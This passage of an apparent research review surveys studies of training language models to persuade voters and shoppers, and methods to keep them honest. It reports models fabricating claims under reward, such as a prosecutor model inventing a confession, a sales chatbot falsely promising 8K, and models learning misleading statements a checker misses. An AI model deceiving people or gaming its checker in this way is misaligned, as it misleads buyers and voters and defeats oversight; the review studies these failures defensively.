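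Imitation may have failed because one person's change of mind is a noisy measure of how good an argument is. A dialogue can rank among the most persuasive because the participant was easy to persuade or answered carelessly when asked again, and fine-tuning still trains the model to copy it. A reward model that learns from tens of thousands of conversations, including unpersuasive ones, can average out some of this noise.

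The Llamas' gain in accuracy from imitation may have come from copying GPT-4o, which produced many of the dialogues and made more accurate claims than the small Llama. El and Zou's models imitated their own drafts, so they had no more accurate model to learn from.

Selection did less for commercial models that their developers had already trained heavily. It changed persuasion by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third, for a weighted average of +0.63. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A simple calculation supports this. If the candidates' true persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the reward model's scores correlate with it at ρ, the expected gain per reply is

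ρ · s · mₖ,

where mₖ is the average of the highest of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.63 for 12 and 1.87 for 20. Halving the spread between candidates halves the gain, while going from 12 candidates to 20 raises it by only about 15%.

All the candidates for a given reply also followed the same persuasion strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model choosing between strategies would do better, and consider their result a lower limit.

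### Information density and accuracy

The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell personal stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or listen carefully before arguing. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and the listening approach did worse than the basic instruction.

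Across these instructions, persuasion tended to rise with information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Across all combinations of model, instruction and training, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects that the researchers could explain.

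However, information density explains little of the gain from best-of-12 selection. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The reward model must mostly have selected replies for other qualities, such as which claims they made or how well they answered the person.

The extra claims tended to be less accurate. When instructed to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

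The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version shifted them by 11.8. In a direct comparison that adjusted for people's starting views, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from further training by OpenAI, which hasn't published the details. This routine update changed persuasion more than best-of-k selection did in any group of models, and more than the 1.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from ten times as much computing power. A campaign or regulator that tests a model once therefore can't assume the result still holds after the supplier updates it.

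The researchers also estimated how persuasive AI could be under the most favourable conditions. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of language model, instruction, training and personalisation was predicted to be most persuasive, then measured how much those conversations actually persuaded people.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
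| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Someone in the right-hand column heard about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

### Whether false claims persuade

These results could mean that false claims persuade people, or that a model makes more mistakes when it tries to supply more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the larger Llama to use fabricated information. Compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts, this raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points and lowered its persuasive effect by 0.7 points (p = 0.16). The p-value implies an interval from about −1.7 to 0.3 points, so the instruction to fabricate is unlikely to have made the model much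 more persuasive.

The test was limited because the model barely followed the instruction, making only 2.5 more inaccurate claims per hundred. A conversation full of well-chosen inventions might have a different effect. But in the rest of the data, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth".

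In the later experiments with debaters and professional canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that their partner had lied.

This suggests that in audience-preference training, people's reactions reward a model for making more claims, whether or not the claims are true. If a model's first ten facts are sound and its next ten are shaky, training that favours longer lists of facts will lower accuracy even though nobody prefers falsehood. An evaluator should therefore report both the number of claims and the share that are false, since either can rise without the other.

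### Personalisation, and what lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of tailoring AI messages to each person, a tactic many people fear will be used to persuade voters. The methods were giving models the person's initial opinion and reasons, fine-tuning models on dialogues that included personal details such as age and party, and giving the same details to the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

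Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear advantage for tailored messages. A half-point gain could still help a campaign that reaches millions of people, but an evaluator with limited time would learn more by checking how many claims a model makes and how many are true.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect remained. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the follow-up came after five to ten months. Among people who answered again, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

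So a small effect can last for most of a year, and it is unlikely to come only from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But a campaign that talks to voters in January would keep little of the benefit by November. It would have to talk to them shortly before they vote, or repeatedly, and these experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations have a larger effect than one.

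### A smaller study with a different result

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict the British findings. It found that training models by imitation made them more persuasive, but training them on preferences didn't. The researchers had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC, and measured each person's opinion before and after each text.

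Four groups read texts from either GPT-4 or an eight-billion-parameter Llama at one of three stages of training. Llama was trained first on conspiracy websites, then to imitate arguments from a collection the AI company Anthropic published for persuasion research, and finally on pairs of those arguments. A fifth group read neutral texts.

| Text | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
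| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after conspiracy texts | 0.103 |
| The same, after imitating arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, after training on preferences | 0.185 |

Imitation raised the average change by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006). Training on preferences then added 0.03, which could easily be chance. Imitation helped most with people whose initial agreement was low and barely helped with those whose agreement was high.

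The last stage used identity preference optimisation (IPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. For a claim *x*, a winning argument y_w and a losing one y_l, it minimises the average of

[ log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) − 1/(2τ) ]².

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed reference copy. The first two terms measure how much more the model favours the winner over the loser than the reference does. The loss is zero when that difference reaches the target 1/(2τ). If τ is 0.5, the target is 1, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's should grow by a factor of about 2.7 and then stop.

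The two studies used the same words for rather different things.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people saw | A conversation | One text per issue |
| What the model imitated | Dialogues that had moved people most | Arguments, apparently whether or not they had worked |
| Imitation compared with | A model trained on ordinary dialogue | A model trained on conspiracy texts |
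| How audience reactions came in | A reward model chose among replies | Pairs of arguments changed the model |
| People in the experiment | 27,605 | 835 |

Most of the disagreement about imitation may come from studies using different baselines. A model trained on conspiracy pages is a weak baseline, and training it on ordinary arguments could make it more persuasive just by teaching it to argue in an organised way. Hackenburg and colleagues instead compared imitation with a model that could already hold a competent conversation.

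In Dalmiere and colleagues' study, only the last stage used information about which arguments had persuaded people, so it is the closest to audience-preference training. But the pairs used in that stage gave the model little to learn from. They came from the same collection the model had just imitated, and they appear to compare one reader's change of mind with another's, which adds a lot of noise.

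The sample was too small to show that the preference-training stage was useless, as Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge. The interval for its effect, calculated from their averages, runs from about −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, and the upper end is more than three-quarters of what imitation added. The researchers also didn't register their plan in advance. GPT-4's texts were personalised and written to persuade, yet they did no better than neutral ones. That conflicts with the 6-point effect of GPT-4o's short messages in Britain, and raises the possibility that something about the texts or the scale hid real effects. The study is a reason to test each training method separately, but it isn't strong evidence that training on preferences fails.

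### Choosing between real candidates

People's opinions about policy affect their votes only indirectly. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with chatbots about real candidates before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country, and instructed the chatbots to be respectful and stick to facts.

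In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. According to the news service Science in Poland, the study reports that these effects are roughly four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The effect in Canada was nearly three times as large as in the United States.

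Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares those who talked to a candidate's own chatbot with those who talked to the rival's.

| Candidate | Difference in intended vote, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris (US) | +3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Trump (US) | +2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Carney (Canada) | +8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Poilievre (Canada) | +9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
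| Trzaskowski (Poland) | +9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Nawrocki (Poland) | +6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Rand, also a senior author of this study, told the news agency AFP that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). That is about the size of the gaps in the table, but each gap combines the effects of two opposing chatbots, and a campaign runs only one. Comparing people's answers before and after talking to one chatbot gives a better estimate of what a campaign might gain. In Canada, 5.0% more people intended to vote for Carney after talking to his chatbot than before, and 7.2% more intended to vote for Poilievre after talking to the version of his chatbot that used facts. In the United States, the equivalent figures were 2.1% for Harris and 1.4% for Trump.

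Lin and colleagues told some of the Canadian chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, which cut their effect on intentions to vote for Poilievre by 6.9 points, or about 70%. The same instruction made no significant difference for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference in Poland either.

The chatbots also made some supporters more likely to say they would vote. Among Americans who weren't already certain to vote, talking to their own side's chatbot rather than the other side's raised their stated chance of voting by 4 to 5 points. More than half the sample had already put their chance at 100%, which limited the average effect. People who sign up for political surveys are probably more engaged than the voters a campaign most needs to turn out.

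Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A hidden persuader might do better, because people would be less on guard, or worse, because they would have less reason to keep reading. Nature Asia also quotes the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Evaluators should therefore measure accuracy separately for each candidate or party, because an average could hide the fact that a model misinforms people mainly on behalf of one side.

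### How much of this would reach an election

None of these studies checked how people voted. Whether the effects would matter in a real campaign depends on how many people a chatbot can reach, what else those people hear, and how many of them are open to changing their vote.

#### Getting people to talk

A chatbot can persuade only the voters who are willing to talk to it. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and spent $199.74 to get 55 conversations in which the user typed at least one message. Offering $1 for a conversation worked better, but even then, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement typed two or more messages, which is less than 1%.

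At that rate, a million viewers would produce about 8,800 conversations. If each conversation had the same effect as one with the Harris chatbot, and the change lasted until polling day, the campaign would gain about 190 votes. With the effect of the Poilievre chatbot, it would gain about 640.

Chen and colleagues used their recruitment costs to estimate the cost of persuading one voter. In their survey experiments, a chatbot and a video each raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points a month later. Each chatbot conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68 to obtain. Dividing that by the one-month effect of 0.05 gives $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with their estimate of $100 for video advertising on YouTube.

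That comparison depends on assumptions that favour the chatbot, and other assumptions reverse the result. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where people ignore advertisements. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest answer for video and assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect.

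| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video advertising | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1%, chatbot 100% (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Video 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Both 14% | $7 | $340–530 |

A chatbot probably keeps more of its effect than a video does, because someone who chooses to chat is paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than paid survey participants, so it is too high to assume that a chatbot keeps 100% of its effect. By the experts' median estimate, video was cheaper in 2025. These prices are for changing one opinion about tuition fees, and changing someone's vote for president would almost certainly cost more.

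If a more persuasive model had a 50% larger effect after a month and recruitment cost the same, the chatbot's price would fall to between about $32 and $49. Video would still be cheaper under the experts' median assumption.

The main reply to the argument about attention is that campaigns may not have to buy it. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. In the debater and canvasser study, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind these chatbots could influence opinion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Campaigns can also hold conversations by text message, as some reportedly did with AI in 2026. Text messages reach people who would never click on an ad for a chatbot, although those people may not stay for 14 minutes, the length of a typical conversation in that study.

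#### Hearing from both sides

Each participant in these experiments heard from only one persuader about a given issue or election. In a contested election, both campaigns can use the same technology, and much of the effect should cancel out if they reach the same people with equal skill. None of these studies tested this by having the same person talk to both sides' chatbots.

Opponents can also try to discredit the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive to those who had first received information suggesting that it was politically biased. Telling people that the persuader is an AI seems to reduce its persuasiveness much less. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI persuaded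 people as well as one that claimed to be human.

Opposing campaigns cancel each other out only if they are well matched, though. A campaign with more money, better data or earlier access to a strong model could keep an advantage, and in many local races only one side may have the means to run such a system.

#### How many voters are open to persuasion

Most voters in a presidential election know the candidates well and made up their minds long ago. Chen and colleagues cite a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, in which Kalla and David Broockman found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. That evidence comes from real campaigns, so it deserves more weight here than any survey. But it covers human canvassers, phone calls, mail and advertising, and AI conversations may have different effects.

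Lin and colleagues' results fit the idea that familiar choices are harder to shift. The effects were smallest for Harris and Trump. According to Scientific American, the largest came from a group of 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Few voters would have had a settled view on that. An AI campaign could therefore more plausibly change the result of a primary, local election or referendum than that of a presidential election, and an evaluator who tests only famous candidates may underestimate the risk.

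#### Evidence from real behaviour

In the experiment that came closest to a field test, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence.

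This answers the objection that people only change their survey answers. But the stake was only a pound, which the researchers had just given them. When people received another pound about four and a half months later, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Changing an opinion and prompting an action may also require different messages. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by members of the same group, measured whether conversations led people to sign petitions and donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise its results as showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information did less to produce political action. A model trained on what changes people's stated opinions could therefore learn to recite factual claims, some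 of them false, without making people more likely to vote.

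## Training for sales or votes without rewarding deception

A developer can try to keep a model honest by changing its instructions, the question the audience answers, the choice of training examples, or the reward. The easiest option is to tell the model to be truthful, but this does little once training starts to reward something else.

### Telling the model to be truthful

El and Zou put this instruction in every writing prompt, so their results can't show how much it helped.

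Rejection fine-tuning can weaken an instruction to stay true to the facts. Each training example pairs a prompt containing that instruction with the draft that won. If the winning draft contains an invented detail, such as a silicone case, training makes the model more likely to invent details even when the prompt forbids it.

The Old Bailey experiment tested stronger instructions to be honest. Its basic prompt told the prosecutor model to be honest about what it presented, but after reinforcement learning the model still fabricated more than six claims per case. Wei and colleagues then wrote a much longer prompt that defined 31 permitted persuasion tactics and 11 forbidden ones, including false information and misrepresentation. Before any training, this prompt cut forbidden tactics per case by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Training on the juror's belief soon brought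 the tactics back. In some cases the model correctly identified the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument.

Showing the model honest examples worked better at first. Before reinforcement learning began, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the prosecutor on 614 conversations that contained no forbidden tactics. Examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, cut forbidden tactics by 45% for the smaller prosecutor and 16% for the larger. This effect also faded during reinforcement learning, although these models stayed somewhat more honest than those trained without the examples. A company that fine-tunes on careful sales copy and then rewards purchases should expect the same decline, so an evaluator has to test the final model.

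### Asking for the rating after the outcome

A second remedy changes when the audience gives its verdict, not the prompt. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot in a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*. The chatbot could see the features of three products. The customer couldn't, and had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. After talking to the chatbot, the customer bought one of the products or left. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared conversations from two shops.

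In the ordinary version, the customer chose the more satisfying conversation as soon as it ended. The hindsight version delayed that choice until the customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A model simulates this outcome, so no real purchase is needed, and the method is therefore called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

To measure whether the advice served the customer, Liang and colleagues defined a utility score U:

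- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- U = −1 if the product lacks the required feature;
- otherwise, U = (lowest price of any suitable product) ÷ (price paid).

In one example, a customer who needs 8K is choosing among three televisions. A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while B costs $1,010 with no resolution given. The customer scores 1 by buying C and 1,438 ÷ 1,860 = 0.77 by buying A. Buying B scores −1 if it turns out not to have 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer bought B. The one trained with hindsight recommended C.

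Across the whole test set, training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings raised average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while average utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight ratings, utility was +0.18 but satisfaction was only 0.41, so the honest chatbot was much less pleasing in simulation.

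#### Why hindsight removes the incentive

An immediate rating reflects what the customer expects from the product, and the chatbot can change that expectation just by talking. Liang and colleagues write the two values as

immediate: E[U], with s drawn from b(s | z); hindsight: E[U], with s drawn from P(s).

Here s is the true state of the product, z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, b is what the customer then believes, and P is the simulator's estimate, made without reading the conversation. A false claim raises the first value by changing b, but it doesn't affect P. Even a poor simulator helps, because the chatbot can't influence its errors. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot model simulated the outcomes instead of the 70-billion-parameter model, utility was still positive, at 0.12.

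Suppose that none of the other sets is suitable and that 30% of sets like B have 8K. If the chatbot claims that B has it and the customer is 95% convinced, the customer expects a utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the chatbot admits that the listing doesn't say, the customer leaves without buying and gets 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the claim. Once customers find out whether B has 8K, the claim turns out to give them an average utility of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so ratings collected then favour the admission.

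But if 80% of such sets have 8K, the guess earns +0.60 in hindsight, and training rewards it. The silicone watch case may well be an example, since so many cases are silicone. Hindsight discourages claims that leave buyers worse off on average, but not lucky guesses, so a company still needs to check claims against the source text.

#### The test on people

Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots with 200 people recruited through Prolific. Each person was given a requirement, asked a chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

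| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The top row may matter most to a company, because people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at the time. A company that tracked only satisfaction after each chat would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

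Although the study had 200 participants, its evidence is limited because it used only ten shopping scenarios. The chatbots' replies were also written in advance, so everyone who asked the same question in a scenario got the same answer. The published p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for utility, assume that every participant is independent. The gap is large enough that it is probably real, but its size could easily change with other scenarios. Participants also regretted losing a feature that the researchers had told them to want.

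#### Where hindsight fails

Buyers usually learn about the product they bought but not the ones they passed over. Liang and colleagues report a case in which this misled the training. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwasher A cost $950 and B cost $770, and both had adjustable racks. C cost $584, with no information about its racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, found that the racks were adjustable, and saw no reason to complain. Utility was 770 ÷ 950 = 0.81, but the rating did not reflect the extra $180 the customer spent.

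Training on hindsight ratings can lead a model to stop making false claims about one product but leave out a better one. Showing the rater the facts about every option would close this gap, and a company with a full catalogue can do that in simulation. Real returns and complaints don't provide all those facts, and training on them is slow. The problem is even harder for a campaign, because a voter may never learn what a different vote would have brought. The nearest equivalent is probably to have simulated voters read the candidate's full biography after the statement and then vote, which would at least expose invented credentials. Liang and colleagues tested shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, but not elections.

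### Starting from checked facts

*AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that accuracy reduces sales, which developers often assume. Its system writes descriptions of homes for sale. It receives the listing's recorded facts, such as price, floor area and number of bathrooms, and a separate model predicts which selling points those facts support. The system then picks the points that match a buyer's stated tastes or are rare among similar homes, and GPT-4o writes the text.

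About 100 people from Illinois each compared ten pairs of descriptions of Chicago homes while viewing the photographs and basic facts. The system's descriptions beat those by professional estate agents 70% of the time. On the Elo scale, used to rank chess players, the agents scored 947, plain GPT-4o 1,052, GPT-4o with the supported selling points 1,151, and the full system 1,318. These ratings somewhat exaggerate the difference, since the system's 371-point lead over the agents corresponds to an 89% win rate, not 70%.

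GPT-4o and human checkers both rated the system more accurate than the agents on facts that have to be exact, and about as accurate on looser ones such as location. Fine-tuning a model on the agents' descriptions made it less faithful, with habits like describing a home of 1,828 square feet as "nearly 2,000". A company that trains a model on its past sales copy may therefore teach it to exaggerate even before training it on customers' choices.

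However, the accuracy score covers only the recorded facts that a description mentions, not selling points such as a bright room or a luxurious kitchen. The model that predicts these selling points was right only 69% of the time on test listings, and it learned them partly from agents' descriptions. One buyer read that a flat was in the "top 2% for amenities" and called the claim nonsense. Wu and colleagues did not train the system on buyers' choices, so their result shows that grounded text can sell, but not that it stays grounded under such training.

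For the products in El and Zou's study, the equivalent step would be to add the missing details to the descriptions first. A model given a watch's material, weight and battery life has less need to guess them.

### Dropping winning drafts that fail a check

In rejection fine-tuning, it is simplest to check facts after the vote and before training. The developer splits each winning draft into claims, compares them with the source text, and discards the draft if any claim lacks support.

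The check doesn't have to be very good to stop a fault from spreading. Suppose a draft with a rare fault beats a clean draft with probability *q*, and the check catches a fraction *c* of the faulty winners. Each round then multiplies the fault's share by about 2q(1 − c), so the fault becomes rarer if

c > 1 − 1/(2q).

If *q* is 60%, catching one in six faulty winners is enough. Even if faulty drafts won every time, catching just over half of them would be enough. At the rates El and Zou found with their probe, the developer would lose only about 25 of 1,024 training examples, though a stricter claim-by-claim check would probably reject more.

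If the winning draft fails the check, the developer can train on the losing draft instead, provided that one passes. Dropping the product would remove mostly products with thin descriptions, which are the ones on which the model most needs practice at not guessing. With text feedback, the developer also has to drop customers' comments about rejected drafts, or the model will still learn to predict praise for unsupported claims like the one about silicone.

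The honest examples in the Old Bailey experiment came from this kind of filter, but Wei and colleagues applied it only once, before reinforcement learning, and its benefit faded. Applying it in every round might preserve the benefit, but neither they nor El and Zou tested this. El and Zou propose using probes during training as future work and warn that no set of probes will catch every fault.

### Penalising forbidden tactics

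Reinforcement learning allows a direct penalty. Wei and colleagues changed the prosecutor's reward to

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 r_f − 0.3 Σₖ xₖ,

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's belief in guilt before and after the three arguments, r_f is the small bonus for correct format, and xₖ is 1 if a judge model finds forbidden tactic *k* anywhere in the conversation. With a juror who starts at 10%, persuasion can earn at most 0.9, so three forbidden tactics cancel even a perfect result.

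The table shows the change after 200 training steps, with the long list of tactics in the prompt.

| Model and starting point | Forbidden tactics per case | Shift in the juror's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, no examples | −57% | +27% |
| Larger, no examples | −55% | +26% |
| Smaller, after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −72% | +31% |
| Larger, after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | −61% | +49% |

The penalised models became more persuasive and less deceptive, which is the best evidence so far that persuasion and honesty don't have to conflict. But they made less than half the gain in persuasion that training produced without the penalty. Unpenalised training had raised the shift in belief by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger, although those runs used the shorter prompt.

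In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. Without the penalty, the smaller model invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video from the pub, although the collection of trials ends in 1913, before such video existed. After training with the penalty, it argued from the recorded evidence that a constable had found the clothes under a bed and that both men had denied seeing the bag. The juror's belief still rose from 10% to 82% in two rounds.

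The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than it reduced distortions of fact, perhaps partly because of its formula. Because xₖ is either 0 or 1, the first fabricated claim lowers the reward by 0.3 and later ones don't lower it further. An invented confession that raises the juror's belief by 0.4 also still increases the reward overall. Penalizing each unsupported claim would fix the first problem, and a seller who can't tolerate any false claims could set the reward for a message containing one to zero.

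Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, penalise the effect on the listener instead. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with five features, such as a garage and a garden. After each message, a model estimates what the buyer believes about each feature, and the paper measures deception as the distance between those beliefs and the truth. This measure matched human judgments of deception better than the others they tried, including counts of false statements. Training against it produced a model that was 77.6% less deceptive than other instruction-tuned models, though this figure does not compare the model with itself before training. The measure is useful for sales because it also captures when true statements or silence mislead a buyer.

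### Keeping the model close to the original

Many developers penalise drift, as Meta did with AdLlama, to stop a model from moving too far from the text it used to write. This penalty is unlikely to preserve the model's honesty. If 2% of its messages contain an unsupported claim, the share can double to 4% with a KL divergence of only 0.008, which is very little drift. A limit loose enough to allow useful learning will therefore do little to prevent the extra unsupported claims.

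The penalty also can't tell a false selling point from a true one. If a feature of a message adds *a* to the reward and training runs to its optimum, the odds of that feature rise by a factor of

exp(a/β),

where β is the weight on drift. Take a claim that appears in 2% of messages and adds 0.05 to the reward. With β at 0.01, its share would climb to about 75%, and with β at 0.1, only to 3.3%. A true claim that was equally rare and equally attractive would be held back just as much.

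Experiments fit this picture, though none of them was a proper test. Wei and colleagues tried only one drift weight, 0.01, and fabrication still multiplied. El and Zou cite work by Kaczér and colleagues in which a drift penalty reduced the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning but also hurt performance. Limiting drift helps prevent the gibberish that reward models sometimes score highly, but it is a poor substitute for checking claims.

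### How a model learns to satisfy the checker

Training can favor deception that a checker misses, even if the model doesn't understand the checker. Suppose that 2% of drafts are misleading. Half of these contain an invented fact, which the checker catches 80% of the time, and the other half contain a true statement that misleads, which the checker never catches. Both kinds beat clean drafts 60% of the time. After five rounds with the checker filtering drafts, invented facts have almost disappeared, but misleading true statements have grown from 1% to about 2.5% of drafts. More drafts are therefore misleading than at the start, and the checker flags almost none of them.

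The instructions for the Old Bailey judge show where such gaps might be. The judge counts an invented witness or document as fabrication, but not a claim that something is missing, such as "there is no alibi", or a conclusion from the evidence, however unjustified. Omission isn't among the 11 forbidden tactics. In the case of the stolen bag, one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room. The penalised model left this testimony out of its first two arguments. A prosecutor may be entitled to leave it to the defence, but nobody has the job of telling a shopper what a sales pitch omits.

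The list of permitted tactics includes time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear, which Akbulut and colleagues treated as warning signs in their study of manipulation. If a company copied the list to train a sales model, it would not penalise those tactics, and the model could learn to use them more.

Wei and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B, as the juror, the source of the penalty and the final evaluator. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations agreed with 95% of them. That supports the verdicts, but the reviewers saw them before judging, and the penalised models in the sample had trained for 100 steps, not the 200 behind the main results. The safest arrangement is to keep a second checker, with different instructions and from a different developer, out of training. If the training checker flags fewer messages over time but the second checker doesn't, the model has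 probably learned what the first one misses. People should also read some of the messages that both checkers pass.

Wei and colleagues trained models to recognise false claims so that the models could check their own output. The training examples included real evidence, paraphrased evidence, subtly altered evidence and the models' own inventions. The models became almost perfect at telling true from false, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as before. A vendor's proof that its model can spot false claims is therefore not evidence that the model avoids making them.

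### What providers refuse to train

The company that hosts a model can refuse the training. OpenAI's service refused El and Zou's election job but accepted their sales and social media jobs.

The refusal depended on the subject of the training, not on whether it rewarded deception. It would presumably also have stopped a campaign that removed every draft contradicting the candidate's biography, while a shop that rewards invented product features could go ahead. El and Zou report how much more persuasive gpt-4o-mini became at selling, but not how often it misrepresented the products, so their paper doesn't show whether the permitted training was harmless.

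One rejected job in 2025 is also weak evidence of what a provider allows now, because providers can change their rules and filters. A provider's rule about training may differ from its rule about using a finished model for political messages. A regulator who wants to rely on such a safeguard should ask the provider for both rules in writing and submit test jobs, including some that describe campaign messages in neutral terms.

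A provider that refuses a fine-tuning job can't stop the customer from training an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. El and Zou used their university's computers to train Llama and Qwen on the election task. The developer of a downloaded model can forbid deceptive uses in its licence, but it doesn't see the training data or the messages. A campaign can also apply best-of-k selection to a hosted model's drafts, which requires no fine-tuning that the provider could refuse.

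## Checking sales messages against consumer protection law

Courts and regulators judge a sales message mainly by what it leads buyers to believe, so a reviewer can apply most of consumer law without knowing how a company trained its model. The three pitches for the Garmin watch case are good examples to test. The first doesn't mention the material, the second praises "high-quality materials", and the third includes a made-up claim that the case is silicone.

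### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and in its policy statement on deception the FTC (1983) set out three elements that it still applies:

- a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers;
- the consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances;
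- it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

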